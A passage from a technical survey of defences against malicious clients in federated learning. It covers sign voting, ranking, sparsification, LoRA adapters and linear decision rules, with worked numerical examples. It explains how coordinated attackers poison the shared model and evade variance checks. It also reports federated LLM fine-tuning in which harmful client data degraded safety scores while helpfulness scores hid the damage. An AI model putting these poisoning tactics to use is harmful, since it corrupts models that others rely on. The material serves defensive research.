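wⱼ ← wⱼ + s · sign(sign(u₁ⱼ) + … + sign(uₙⱼ)).

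An update of −100 now counts as much as an update of −0.001. In the running example, whenever w is between 0 and 3, the 12 clients of the larger group vote down and the other 6 honest clients vote up. The two malicious clients can make the vote 14 to 6 or 12 to 8, but down wins either way. Below 0, all 18 honest clients vote up. The model therefore ends up within one step of 0 regardless of how the malicious clients vote.

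The honest optimum is 1, however, so the vote's suboptimality is 0.5 with or without an attack. The penalty with λ = 2 has a suboptimality of only 0.06 under attack. The vote is completely resistant here because it ignores the size of the smaller group's updates, which an average would use.

Under voting, attackers have no influence until they can turn the majority, whereas under clipping their influence grows gradually with the malicious fraction δ. Once they can turn it, they change the step from −s to +s, a difference of 2s in that parameter, or up to 2s√d over the whole model. If the 18 honest clients were joined by seven malicious ones who all voted up, the up votes would win by 13 to 12 and drive the model to 3, where the suboptimality is 2, even though only 28% of the clients would be malicious. Fewer attackers are needed when the honest clients are more evenly divided.

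*SignSGD* (2022) proves convergence against malicious clients who cooperate and know everyone's gradients, provided their fraction is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the probability that an honest client votes for the correct sign. This means that correct honest votes must on average make up more than half of all votes. The limit is 50% if honest clients are always right and drops to 17% if they are right 60% of the time. In the running example, the correct direction between 0 and 1 is up, but only a third of honest clients vote for it, so the condition fails even without attackers. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) derives an explicit bound on the probability that the vote is wrong under such attackers and uses that bound to derive a convergence rate.

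Sign voting can withstand a large minority of attackers. *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018) reports a test in which seven machines trained an image classifier on ImageNet while up to three of them sent the opposite of their own votes. Training still worked, though with three attackers it was slightly unstable until the experimenters retuned the learning rate. Multi-Krum, a relative of Krum, can be set to tolerate at most two attackers out of seven, and it failed badly when there were more. The attack was fairly mild, since each attacker reversed its own vote without considering the others' votes.

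A vote also takes one bit per parameter instead of the usual 32. The server needs only the totals, so voting can work under secure aggregation if clients prove that every hidden entry is +1 or −1.

### Voting with rankings

In federated rank learning, introduced in *FRL* (2021), clients vote on which connections, or edges, of a large neural network to keep. The network's weights are random and never change, so training only selects edges. Each client uses its data to rank the edges by importance and sends the ranking to the server, which combines the rankings and keeps the edges that rank highest overall.

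Because a client sends a ranking of edges instead of numerical values, it can't exaggerate its update by sending larger numbers. Suppose the server adds up the positions that clients give each edge, from 1 for the least important to m for the most. One client can then change the gap between two edges' totals by at most m − 1, compared with not voting. It also can't rank every edge as most important, provided the server checks that each position occurs exactly once.

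In a small example, the server keeps the two edges with the highest totals out of four. The rankings from 18 honest clients add up to 60, 50, 40 and 30. Two malicious clients can narrow the gap between the second and third edges by 2 × 3 = 6, but the gap is 10, so the server keeps the same two edges. If the honest totals were 60, 46, 44 and 30, the same two clients could replace the second edge with the third. An edge is safe only if its total is far enough from the cutoff. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) confirms that ranking-based training is not inherently robust, because some edges are particularly vulnerable.

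*FRL* reports greater robustness to untargeted poisoning and less communication than federated averaging. However, the final model has to be part of the original random network, so a team that wants to adjust the weights of an existing model would need another method.

### Changing only a few parameters at a time

A server can also restrict the directions in which the model's parameters can change. *SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar et al., 2021) combines such a restriction with norm clipping. Each round works as follows.

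1. The clients train, and their updates are clipped to norm τ.
2. The server averages the updates and adds the average (with some momentum from earlier rounds) to a running total W.
3. It finds the k entries of W with the largest absolute values and changes only those k parameters of the model.
4. It sets those entries of W to zero and carries the rest over to the next round.

The idea is that attackers usually want to change different parameters from the honest majority. They need large entries to get those parameters into the top k, but clipping makes large entries scarce. The restriction applies to the averaged update, so it doesn't require access to individual updates.

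Clipping still provides the limit on a single client's influence. Choosing the top k reduces how much of a malicious update reaches the model each round, but the remainder stays in W. If an entry must reach 1 to be applied and the attackers add 0.1 to it every round, it reaches the model after about ten rounds unless honest updates cancel those additions. With only one parameter, as in the running example, choosing the top k has no effect.

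Panda and colleagues attribute the benefit to limiting how errors spread. An attack shifts the model, which changes the honest clients' gradients, and these can move the model further from a clean run. In their analysis, the gap between a poisoned and a clean run can grow each round by a factor of up to 1 + ηdc, where d is the number of parameters and c measures how strongly one gradient entry reacts to a change in the model. If each run changes only k parameters per round, the two updates can differ in at most 2k parameters, so 2k replaces d. For a model with 7 million parameters and k = 1,000, this makes the ηdc term 3,500 times smaller.

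That is a large improvement, but the original bound was useless. With c = 0.25, the paper's value for a single-layer network, and a step of 0.1, the gap could still grow 51-fold in every round. The paper's closed formula for the final gap, called a certified radius, gives much smaller numbers when the step is below 1. The formula seems to be mistaken, since the product of the growth factors from each round can exceed its result.

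The experimental results are much better than the theory. Panda and colleagues simulated up to 100,000 devices with very different data. Of these devices, 2% to 3% were malicious and sent identical updates. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the final model gave the answers the attackers wanted. All the defences also clipped updates.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | FEMNIST |
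|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping alone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6 | 81.4 | 100 | did not converge |
| Bulyan (outlier removal) | 36.2 | 81.8 | 100 | did not converge |
| SparseFed | 4.6 | 23 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

Clipping alone, with a radius of 5, failed completely against these attacks. SparseFed reduced the L1 distance between the poisoned and clean models from 73,000 to 31,000 on CIFAR-10.

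SparseFed can lower test accuracy by more than the 1% maximum that Panda and colleagues give in their introduction. In their own comparison without attackers, accuracy was 90.0% with no defence, 88.0% with clipping, 87.0% with SparseFed at k = 50,000 and 79.8% at k = 1,000. They chose k = 1,000 for every dataset in the table except FEMNIST. Much of the protection may therefore have come with a loss of about ten percentage points in accuracy, and anyone considering the method should measure both accuracy and attack success at the same k.

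### Shared random directions

*Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger, Bakshi and Bitar, 2025) restricts directions much further. In its method, CyBeR-0, each client sends only a few numbers per round. The server and all clients use a shared seed to generate the same random directions, each a vector of length 1. A client measures its loss a little way forwards and backwards along each direction, then sends the estimated slope multiplied by d, the number of parameters. The server combines the clients' numbers and moves the model along these directions.

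A malicious client can't choose a direction under this scheme. But the scheme doesn't limit the number the client sends, and a huge number moves the model a huge distance.

The server also can't solve this by setting a very low limit on the numbers, because the limit must leave room for honest ones, which are large. A random direction in a large model is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, and multiplying by d, the number of parameters, compensates for that. A typical honest number is therefore about √d times the length of the gradient, or 1,000 times for a model with a million parameters.

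CyBeR-0 therefore relies for protection on a robust aggregation rule, such as the trimmed mean or Krum, which it applies to the numbers before turning them back into a change to the model. Applied afterwards, such a rule could produce a vector outside the shared directions, which a few numbers couldn't describe. Egger and colleagues prove convergence for non-convex losses and moderately different clients, assuming that fewer than half are malicious. In tests on handwritten digits and on fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, they report accuracy comparable to robust methods that send full gradients, with far less communication because of the random directions.

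### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models, keeps the original weight matrix fixed and trains a change of the form BA that is added to it, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, a client sends 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Again, this restricts the directions of the change but not its size, because multiplying B by a million multiplies the whole change by a million.

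Restricting updates to low rank also allows many harmful changes of ordinary size. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Llama3.1-8B with adapters and plain averaging. When 20% of clients trained on harmful conversations, one automatic safety score fell from 90.8 to 60.8 and another from 75.8 to 20.8. The model's score for ordinary conversation didn't fall, so monitoring only usefulness would not have revealed the harm. In *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found that malicious clients can poison federated systems that use low-rank updates.

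Adapters can still be useful in a defence. *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Horus, in which clients share rank-8 adapters for only the first and last layers. The server filters out clients whose A matrices look unusual and gives more weight to those that agree with the previous global direction. With ten clients per round and 20% of them malicious, Horus had the highest accuracy in 49 of 54 combinations of dataset, attack and degree of heterogeneity.

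The filter can't explain all of this, because Horus suggests discarding clients whose scores exceed the 95th percentile, which removes at most one client out of ten, and two were malicious. One comparison suggests that the restriction itself helped. Under one attack on CIFAR-10, a version that shared full updates for only the two chosen layers was 12.9 percentage points more accurate than one that shared all layers. Using adapters in those two layers improved accuracy further.

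### Averaging factors or products

A server that receives the factors A and B from every client can combine them in two ways, which generally give different models. It can multiply each client's factors and average the products, which gives the average of the clients' updates. Or it can average the Bs and the As separately and multiply the results, which also multiplies each client's B by every other client's A.

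Averaging the products BA can give a different result from averaging B and A separately and then multiplying. For example, if the factors are single numbers, one client might send B = 1 and A = 1 while another sends B = −1 and A = −1. Both propose a change of 1, so the average of the products is 1. But B and A each average to 0, so multiplying the averages gives no change, even though the clients agree.

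The choice between averaging products and averaging factors also affects how well clipping the factors limits malicious clients. Suppose the server clips every A and every B to norm 1, so that no client's product has a norm above 1. If the server averages the products, a fraction δ of malicious clients can shift the result by at most δ, compared with sending zero. If it averages the factors, the limit is 2δ − δ², because malicious factors also multiply honest ones. With 10% malicious clients, the limit is 0.10 when averaging products and 0.19 when averaging factors.

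Horus averages the factors separately, whereas Senarath and colleagues average their products. Averaging the products preserves the one-round limit for clipped updates, but the result is larger to send. The average of 20 rank-8 changes can have a rank of up to 160, so the server must send back either a larger matrix or a lower-rank approximation.

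## Making each update a bounded linear function of client data

A linear rule can limit both the direction and the size of a client's update, whereas random directions and low-rank adapters limit only the direction. Each client reports a short list of numbers within a fixed range, and a linear formula that the server chose in advance turns the list into an update. The server can therefore work out the set of possible updates before any client reports.

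Such formulas come from robust optimisation, a branch of operations research for finding decisions that still work under the worst data in a specified set.

### Choosing a rule instead of a decision

Suppose a manufacturer must set this week's production now, but can wait for this week's orders before setting next week's. Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues (2004), in *Adjustable Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, call a decision that can wait "adjustable". To plan next week's production, the manufacturer needs a function that gives a quantity for every possible history of orders.

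Searching over all functions is hopeless in general. Even a rule that only distinguishes high orders from low ones in each of 50 weeks must cover 2⁵⁰ histories (about a million billion), and the quantities depend on one another through the stock they leave behind. Ben-Tal and colleagues found that most problems of this type are NP-hard, so no known method solves all of them in a reasonable time. Thomä, Schiffer and Wiesemann (2024) point out in *A Note on Piecewise Affine Decision Rules* that this is true even with two stages and linear constraints. According to Daryalal, Arslan and Bodur (2023) in *Two-stage and Lagrangian Dual Decision Rules for Multistage Adaptive Robust Optimization*, problems with more stages are in general harder still.

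A linear decision rule makes the problem manageable by restricting the decision to the form Us + b, where s is the list of observed numbers, U is a matrix of coefficients and b is a constant vector. (Strictly speaking, the constant makes the rule affine, and many papers call it an "affine policy".) The manufacturer now has to find only the entries of U and b.

Each constraint must still hold for infinitely many values of s. Suppose a weighted total of the decisions, aᵀ(Us + b), must not exceed c, and every entry of s lies between −S and S. The worst s sets each entry to S or −S, whichever raises the total. The constraint therefore holds for every permitted s exactly when

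aᵀb + S · ‖Uᵀa‖₁ ≤ c.

A single condition now replaces infinitely many. Adding a few variables turns the absolute values in the L1 norm into linear inequalities, so an ordinary linear-programming solver can find the best U and b.

A linear rule can still have many coefficients. Lu and Sturt (2022), in *On the Sparsity of Optimal Linear Decision Rules in Robust Optimization*, study a firm that supplies one warehouse from several factories and knows only an upper and a lower limit for each period's demand. With 5 factories and 240 periods, a linear rule has 144,600 coefficients, since each decision can depend on all earlier demands. They prove that if an optimal linear rule exists, there is one with at most 9,642 non-zero coefficients.

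### Applying the rule to a local update

No published federated defence appears to use linear decision rules, under that name or as an "affine policy" or "adjustable robust" method. The application to updates below is therefore a derivation, and its numbers are illustrative.

Some papers use similar terms but address other problems. *FedLAD* (2025) defends against data poisoning with linear algebra, not decision rules. *Robust Federated Learning* (2020) uses affine functions to describe changes in clients' data, not to compute their updates. It trains a model to withstand these changes, such as a shift in the brightness of clients' images. It searches for the change that raises each client's loss the most, with a penalty on large changes.

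Robust optimisation still suits the problem because it needs no probability distribution for the uncertain data. Daryalal and colleagues mention adversarial participants as one setting where this matters. Manufacturers can usually trust the orders they receive, whereas a malicious client can lie about its data. The worst-case formula nevertheless covers every s in the permitted range, whether or not the client reported it truthfully.

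In the federated version, s is the client's reported signal, a list of m numbers that summarise its data, each between −S and S. The model has d parameters, so U has d rows and m columns. The local update is

u = Us + b.

Every client has the same U and b. The server fixes them before the signals arrive, but it can choose new ones each round based on the current model.

How much the rule reduces accuracy depends on the signal. In linear regression, it may not reduce accuracy at all. If X is a client's table of features, y its list of outcomes and α its learning rate, one gradient step on the squared error gives the update α(Xᵀy − XᵀXw). For a known model w, this is a linear function of the entries of Xᵀy and XᵀX. With ten features there are 65 distinct entries, and the server can calculate the ordinary update if the client reports them. The range S must be wide enough to include honest clients'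 values.

No such fixed summary exists for logistic regression or a neural network, because the prediction inside the gradient isn't linear in the model's parameters, so a linear rule applied to a short summary of the data can only approximate the honest update. If a client reported its whole gradient as the signal, the approximation error would disappear, but with U as the identity matrix, the method would be the same as coordinate clipping.

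### Variance and the largest push in one direction

Two short calculations give the limits. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the honest clients' signals, which has their variances on the diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. The difference between an update and the average update is U times the difference between the signal and the average signal, because b cancels. Multiplying this difference by its own transpose and taking the average gives

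Cov(u) = UΣUᵀ.

The sum of the diagonal entries is the total variance of the updates. Halving every entry of U divides it by four.

For influence, pick a direction v of length 1 in which a push would be harmful. The signal's effect along v is vᵀUs, the sum of the entries of s weighted by the entries of Uᵀv. A malicious client does best by setting each entry to S or −S to match the sign of its weight. Its largest effect is

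S · ‖Uᵀv‖₁.

This is the expression from the manufacturer's constraint, with v in place of a. After averaging and the server step, f malicious clients out of n can move the model along v in one round by at most ηδS‖Uᵀv‖₁ from where it would be if they reported zero signals. The limit is twice as large when measured from where honest signals would put the model, as it was for clipping. The constant b does not affect either limit, since the server adds it whatever the clients report.

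The two limits measure different things, and a rule can do well on one and badly on the other. Take two signals, two parameters and S = 3. The rule changes the first parameter by half the sum of the signals and the second by half their difference:

U = ½ · [1, 1; 1, −1].

Suppose that each honest signal has variance 1 and that an honest client's two signals are always equal, perhaps because they measure nearly the same thing. Then UΣUᵀ has 1 and 0 on its diagonal. Honest updates to the second parameter have zero variance, yet a malicious client that reports 3 and −3 changes that parameter by 3, the most the rule allows. Low variance among honest updates therefore doesn't show that an attacker's influence is small, because attackers can report combinations of signals that honest data never produce.

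To limit the update as a whole, the server can bound the norm of Us by S times the sum of the norms of U's columns. In the example, this gives 4.24, while the true maximum is 3. Finding the true maximum means comparing up to 2ᵐ combinations of extreme signals, which is infeasible for long lists. If b is zero and the server scales U so that the column-norm bound is at most the clipping radius τ, it never has to clip an update.

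The server can also choose U by optimisation, finding the rule closest to the honest response subject to an upper limit on S‖Uᵀv‖₁ for each direction v it wants to protect and another on the total variance. Both limits are convex constraints, so the search is tractable if the measure of closeness is also convex. Σ is a weak point because the server would have to estimate it from reported signals. The server can instead assume the largest possible variance, which is S² for any number between −S and S.

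*Multi-Stage Decision Rules for Power Generation & Storage Investments with Performance Guarantees* (Dvorkin, Mallapragada and Botterud, 2022) adds a variance limit of this sort to linear rules for building power plants and batteries. Minimising expected cost alone postponed investment and made the plan highly uncertain. Capping the variance made the plan steadier but more expensive, and a very tight cap left it almost fixed in advance. The equivalent in federated learning would be a U close to zero, which no attacker could exploit but which would also let the model learn almost nothing.

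### Who calculates the update

As with clipping, the limits hold only if the server calculates u itself or checks a proof that the client did so correctly.

The server can easily calculate the total update itself, even under secure aggregation. The sum of the updates is U times the sum of the clients' signals, plus n · b, so the server needs only the sum of the signals and not the individual ones. Each client still has to prove that every entry of its signal is in range, but this takes m proofs instead of d. If a signal has a thousand entries and the model has a million parameters, the client needs a thousandth as many proofs. This doesn't work with a nonlinear rule, because a server that receives only the sum cannot apply a nonlinear function to each client's signal.

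Clients can still send false signals, because the range check shows only that a signal is possible, not that it is true. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes attacks that optimise a poisoned update until it passes common defences, including the median and Krum. An enforced linear rule prevents clients from crafting updates in this way, but they can still optimise the signal. In one respect, lying becomes easier, since a client can invent m numbers without building a poisoned dataset that produces them.

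### Gain and signal range in the running example

In the one-parameter example, each client reports a signal s, the change it proposes to w. For an honest client, s is its best value minus w. The update rule is u = ks, where k is the gain, and the signal range is S = 3. Honest signals fit within this range as long as w is between 0 and 3.

The two malicious clients both report −3 in every round, so the signals sum to 12 − 18w. Training settles at w = 0.667, as it did with a penalty weight of 3. It would settle at w = 1 if the malicious clients reported zero. The gain k multiplies every signal equally, so any positive k leads to the same value of w, as long as k is small enough for training to settle, here below about 22.

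The gain does affect how quickly the attack damages the model. In each round, the gap between the model and its resting point shrinks by a fraction 0.09k. The table shows how far the attack has pushed the model down, starting from w = 1 with a server step of 0.1.

| Gain k | Variance of honest updates | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.029 | 0.121 | 0.333 |
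| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.123 | 0.300 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.030 | 0.204 | 0.330 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.060 | 0.288 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

With k = 0.1, the variance of the honest updates is a hundred times lower than with k = 1, and the damage after one round is ten times smaller. After enough rounds, the displacement is the same for both values of k. With k = 0.1, it is only 0.029 after ten rounds, and more than ten times that amount will follow in later rounds.

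As long as honest signals fit within the signal range, the model settles at 1 − S/9. Doubling S from 3 to 6 doubles the displacement and leaves the model at 0.333. Reducing S shrinks the displacement until the range starts to cut off honest signals. This cutoff favours the larger honest group, as a small penalty weight does.

A low gain slows honest learning, as a small server step does. If the model starts at w = 0 and nobody attacks, it reaches 0.99 after 50 rounds with k = 1, but only 0.36 with k = 0.1. A low gain therefore best suits a model that is already good and needs only small corrections over a limited number of rounds.

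In a model with a single parameter, the rule adds little to clipping the update. For k = 1 it is identical to clipping at τ = 3, and changing k has the same effect as changing the server step η. The rule differs from clipping in larger models, where U can give each direction its own gain. A server could use a high gain in directions where honest clients need to move the model and a low gain in directions where movement would do harm, if it can tell the two apart.

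### What a linear rule cannot express

The ideal response to a signal may depend on its size but not its sign. For example, clients whose data are unusual in opposite directions might need the same correction, so the ideal response to a signal s between −1 and 1 would be |s|.

A linear rule b + ks takes the values b + k at s = 1 and b − k at s = −1. These average b, while the ideal response is 1 at both ends, so the error is at least 1 − b at one of them. At s = 0 the ideal response is 0, so the error is at least b. Since 1 − b and b sum to 1, at least one of them is 1/2 or more, and every linear rule has a worst error of at least 1/2. The constant rule 1/2, which ignores the signal, achieves this bound and is therefore the best linear rule.

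A linear rule's error can grow with the number of signals. If the ideal response is |s₁| + |s₂| + … + |sₘ|, which a nonlinear rule could compute exactly, the same argument shows that a linear rule has a worst-case error of at least m/2, because the ideal response is m at opposite corners of the range and 0 in the middle.

One remedy is to add |s| to the list of signals. The rule is then linear in the longer list and can reproduce |s| exactly. Georghiou, Wiesemann and Kuhn (2010) develop this idea, called lifting, in *Generalized Decision Rule Approximations for Stochastic Programming via Liftings*. In a federated system, the server should calculate |s| from the reported s. If clients report both numbers, a malicious client can send s = 0 with |s| = 1, which no honest client could send.

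The same impossible combinations cause trouble even without an attacker. The exact set of consistent signals is usually too complicated for a solver, so the common method replaces it with a simpler, larger set. For a signal s between −1 and 1 with one breakpoint at 0, this larger set contains a combination for every s in which |s| appears to be 1. A rule that must be safe against all these combinations can't use the extra signal. Thomä and colleagues prove that this popular form of lifting never improves on plain linear rules in robust problems, and that its known benefits in stochastic problems come from calculating the average cost more accurately. They also propose a refined version that can do better.

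### When linear rules are optimal

For some problems, a linear rule is as good as any function. In one case that can be checked by hand, the constraints and costs are linear, the uncertain data appear only as limits on the right-hand side of the constraints, and the aim is to minimise the worst-case cost. The permitted data also form a simplex, a shape with m + 1 corners in m dimensions, such as a triangle in two dimensions or a tetrahedron in three.

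1. Find the best decision for each corner.
2. There is exactly one linear rule that gives these m + 1 decisions at the m + 1 corners. Use that rule.
3. Any other permitted data point is a weighted average of the corners, so the rule's decision there is the same weighted average of the corner decisions.
4. Because the constraints are linear, this decision satisfies them, and it costs no more than the most expensive corner decision. No other rule can have a lower worst-case cost, since it also has to deal with that corner.

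If each of m signals ranges from −S to S, the set of possible signals has 2ᵐ corners, far too many for one linear rule to match. *On the power and limitations of affine policies in two-stage adaptive optimization* (Bertsimas and Goyal, 2012) shows that linear rules are optimal on a simplex, but that for two-stage problems with m constraints, the worst-case cost of the best linear rule can exceed that of the best function by a factor that grows almost as fast as √m. *On the performance of affine policies for two-stage adaptive optimization* (Bidkhori and Bertsimas) bounds this factor using how symmetric the set of permitted data is and how closely a simplex fits it.

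This suggests having each client report the share of its examples that belongs to each class. The shares are non-negative and add up to 1, so the permitted signals form a simplex, and a linear rule loses nothing in a problem that satisfies the other conditions. But training a neural network doesn't satisfy them, because its loss isn't linear in the parameters, and neither theorem establishes how well a linear rule would train one.

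"Optimal" here also refers only to the worst case. Suppose s lies between −1 and 1, the response must be at least |s|, and smaller responses are better. The constant rule 1 is optimal by this standard because its largest response is 1, the same as that of the ideal rule |s|. If all values of s are equally likely, however, the constant rule's average response is 1 and the ideal rule's is only 1/2.

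### Estimating the loss without knowing the best rule

In that example the best response is known, so the loss from using a linear rule is easy to see. Usually the best response is unknown, because finding it is the intractable problem linear rules are meant to avoid. *Primal and dual linear decision rules in stochastic and robust optimization* (2009) bounds the loss in such cases by applying the linear restriction twice, to the decision and to a second problem called the dual. The best linear decision, called the primal rule, gives an upper limit on the lowest possible objective value, and the restricted dual gives a lower limit.

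The example shows how this works. The response x(s) must satisfy two constraints, x(s) ≥ s and x(s) ≥ −s.

- For the upper limit, a linear response b + ks must reach at least 1 at both ends of the range, and its average cost is b. The cheapest is the constant 1, so the lowest possible average cost is at most 1.
- For the lower limit, choose a weight y(s) between 0 and 1. Multiply the first constraint by y(s) and the second by 1 − y(s), then add them. This gives x(s) ≥ (2y(s) − 1) · s, which holds for every permitted response, linear or not. The average of the right-hand side is therefore a lower limit on the average cost.

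The best weight function jumps from 0 to 1 at s = 0 and gives a lower limit of 1/2, the true optimum. If the weights must be linear, the best choice is y(s) = (1 + s)/2, which makes the right-hand side s², whose average is 1/3.

A designer who didn't know the best response could conclude from this that the lowest possible average cost is between 1/3 and 1. The linear rule has an average cost of 1, so it is at most 2/3 above the minimum. The actual difference is 1/2, so both limits are loose. A narrow gap between the limits would prove that the linear rule is good, but a wide gap could be due to either a poor rule or a loose lower limit.

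Georghiou and colleagues warn that the gap is often wide because linear rules are often crude approximations, so they developed lifting. Dvorkin and colleagues use a lower bound to guarantee that choosing linear rules over a less restrictive method won't, on average, lose more than a known amount of money. They find that the loss depends on how uncertain the data are and how strict the constraints are. Daryalal and colleagues apply linear rules to only some decisions and report considerably smaller gaps than earlier methods on three standard planning problems.

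Lu and Sturt's method found linear rules "within 1% of optimal" 32 times faster than leading solvers in a problem with 240 periods and 5 factories. "Optimal" here means the best linear rule, so a rule within 1% of it could still be far from the best function.

*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Şen, Selvi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest numerical result from machine learning. It trains models on several imperfect data sources and hedges against every distribution consistent with all of them. The exact problem grows exponentially with the number of sources, so the paper restricts the multipliers that link the sources to affine functions of the data. The resulting bound on the loss is exact for quadratic losses when the sources are Gaussian and the allowed deviations have a particular form. In the paper's experiments, the bound stayed close to the exact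 value wherever that could be calculated. For a classifier trained on noisy summary statistics, the method roughly halved the suboptimality compared with using a single source. However, none of the sources was malicious, and the affine restriction was used to simplify the calculation and did not limit any source's influence.

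## Checking variance and accumulated damage over many rounds

Clipping updates to norm τ stops f malicious clients from moving the shared model by more than ηδτ in one round. Even if this bound is tiny, the model can still end up badly damaged, because training runs for hundreds or thousands of rounds and each round starts from the previous round's model. The final damage depends on how much of the shift from each round remains when the next one is added.

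### How pushes accumulate

Take two runs from the same starting model, one under attack and one in which the malicious clients send zero. Let e be the distance between the two models at the start of a round. Each honest client sends a gradient step on its own loss, and each loss has curvature μ, so shifting the model by e changes the client's update by −μe. Honest clients contribute a share 1 − δ of the average, so they remove ημ(1 − δ)e of the displacement in that round. The malicious clients add at most ηδτ. The distance after the round is therefore at most

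(1 − ημ(1 − δ)) · e + ηδτ.

Starting from zero and applying this t times gives a distance of at most

δτ/(μ(1 − δ)) · [1 − (1 − ημ(1 − δ))ᵗ].

As t grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the distance approaches **δτ/(μ(1 − δ))**. At that distance, the honest clients remove as much in each round as the attackers add. The attackers reach this limit by sending the same vector of norm τ every round.

In the running example, η and δ are both 0.1 and μ is 1. With τ = 3, each round keeps 91% of the earlier displacement and adds 0.03. The displacement is 0.03 after one round, about 0.20 after ten and 0.33 in the limit, 11 times what a single round allows. Like the gain of a linear rule, the server step η changes how quickly the damage accumulates but not its final size.

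The same inequality holds for non-quadratic losses if their curvature always lies between μ and some larger value L and the server step is at most 2/((μ + L)(1 − δ)). It also requires that the server never clip an honest update, a condition that is easy to violate. Suppose the server lowers τ to 2. Whenever w is below 1, the updates from the smaller honest group exceed 2 before clipping, so the server cuts them to 2. These six clients' updates then stay the same size however far w falls, and only the other twelve honest clients counter the attack more strongly as it proceeds. The formula predicts a displacement of 0.22, but the true value is 0.33, the same as with τ = 3.

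### Flat directions

The final displacement has μ in the denominator, so it can be very large in directions where honest losses hardly curve. The table fixes η = δ = 0.1 and τ = 3 and varies only the curvature. Its last column assumes the run without an attack is at the honest optimum.

| Curvature μ | After 1 round | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 | In the end | Final suboptimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
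| 1 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 1.98 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 2.87 | 19.8 | 33.3 | 5.6 |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 30.0 | no limit | 0 |

The values in the four rows are still close after ten rounds, so a short test would reveal little about the final damage. A tenfold drop in curvature eventually makes both the displacement and the suboptimality ten times larger.

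The last row describes a perfectly flat direction. The honest clients' loss doesn't change along it, so their data don't hold the model in place, and an attacker can use this to install a backdoor for inputs that honest clients don't have. Of the constraints described so far, only projection onto a fixed set caps the displacement in this row. Neural networks can also have directions of negative curvature, in which honest updates amplify an earlier push. With μ = −0.1, the displacement after 100 rounds is 4.8 instead of 3.

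*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound with the same dependence on curvature for a different quantity, which is how much a trained model's loss on any one input can change when someone replaces a single honest training example. This sensitivity limits how much worse the model can do on new data than on its training data. For gradient descent with robust aggregation, the upper bound contains a term due to malicious clients. That term grows in proportion to the number of rounds for convex losses, which may be flat, but stays fixed and is proportional to 1/μ for losses with curvature of at least μ.

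Boudou and colleagues also prove that growth with the number of rounds is unavoidable for one widely studied aggregation rule when at least a third of the clients are malicious. Their construction relies on attackers who watch the honest updates and adapt to them. Attackers who can only falsify their data before training begins add a smaller term.

### Steady pushes and random pushes

In a flat direction, 100 pushes of 0.03 add up to 3 if they all point the same way. If each push has a random sign, most of them cancel. The expected square of the total is then 100 × 0.03² = 0.09, so the model typically ends up about 0.3 away from where it started. After 10,000 rounds, the total is 300 if the pushes all point the same way and typically about 3 if their signs are random, because the first total grows with the number of rounds and the second with the square root of that number.

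Curvature reduces the difference in displacement between steady and random pushes but doesn't eliminate it. With μ = 1, a steady push displaces the model by 0.33, and random pushes typically displace it by 0.07. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) confirms in experiments that attacks do more damage when they stay consistent across rounds, because inconsistent attacks partly cancel themselves out.

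### Low variance does not mean low bias

Clipping every update to a length of at most τ also limits the updates' total variance to τ², so the average of n independent honest updates has a variance of at most τ²/n. This variance bound helps against ordinary noise but not against an attack, because malicious clients that all send the same vector have no variance among themselves and still shift the average.

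We can separate noise from bias by holding the running example at w = 1 and having the server draw 18 honest clients at random in each round. Their updates have mean 0 and variance 2, while the two malicious clients always send −3. The average of the 20 updates then has a mean of −0.3 instead of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Using a hundred times as many clients of both kinds reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.03 but doesn't reduce the bias, so the mean is still −0.3.

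Over many rounds, noise acts like the random pushes above and bias like the steady ones. With a server step of 0.1, this much noise would move a 20-client model about 0.3 in a flat direction over 100 rounds, while this much bias would move it about 3.

An attack can even lower the variance that the server measures. If both malicious clients copy the larger honest group and send −1, the variance of all 20 updates is 1.89, compared with 2 for the 18 honest clients alone, while the average moves from 0 to −0.1. If the server monitored only variance, the clients would appear to agree slightly more than usual.

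Xu and Shu (2024), in *Defending against model poisoning attack in federated learning*, make a related criticism of methods that discard outliers. Coordinated false updates can shift the centre of the group until an honest update looks like the outlier, and an honest client may also be an outlier simply because clients have different data. Their alternative, MinVar, keeps every update but chooses weights that minimise the variance of the weighted updates. They report better protection than earlier methods on two image datasets. MinVar still relies on attackers being a minority whose updates increase the variance, so it would probably do little against the two copies in the example and might reduce the weight of the smaller honest group.

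### How honest spread hides a harmful update

In the 20-client example, the malicious shift of 0.3 equals one standard deviation of the average, so no one can reliably detect it from a single round. Noise therefore hides an attack just as heterogeneity does, a pattern that Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues describe in *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022).

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that some of this harm is unavoidable for a server without memory. Their theorem covers any method whose result would be the same if someone shuffled the clients' identities separately in every round. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum are all of this kind. For each such method there is a problem with curvature μ on which its expected suboptimality stays at or above a constant times

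δσ²/μ,

where σ² is the variance of an honest client's gradient. More rounds don't remove this error, provided there are enough malicious clients (about 23 for a run of 100 rounds).

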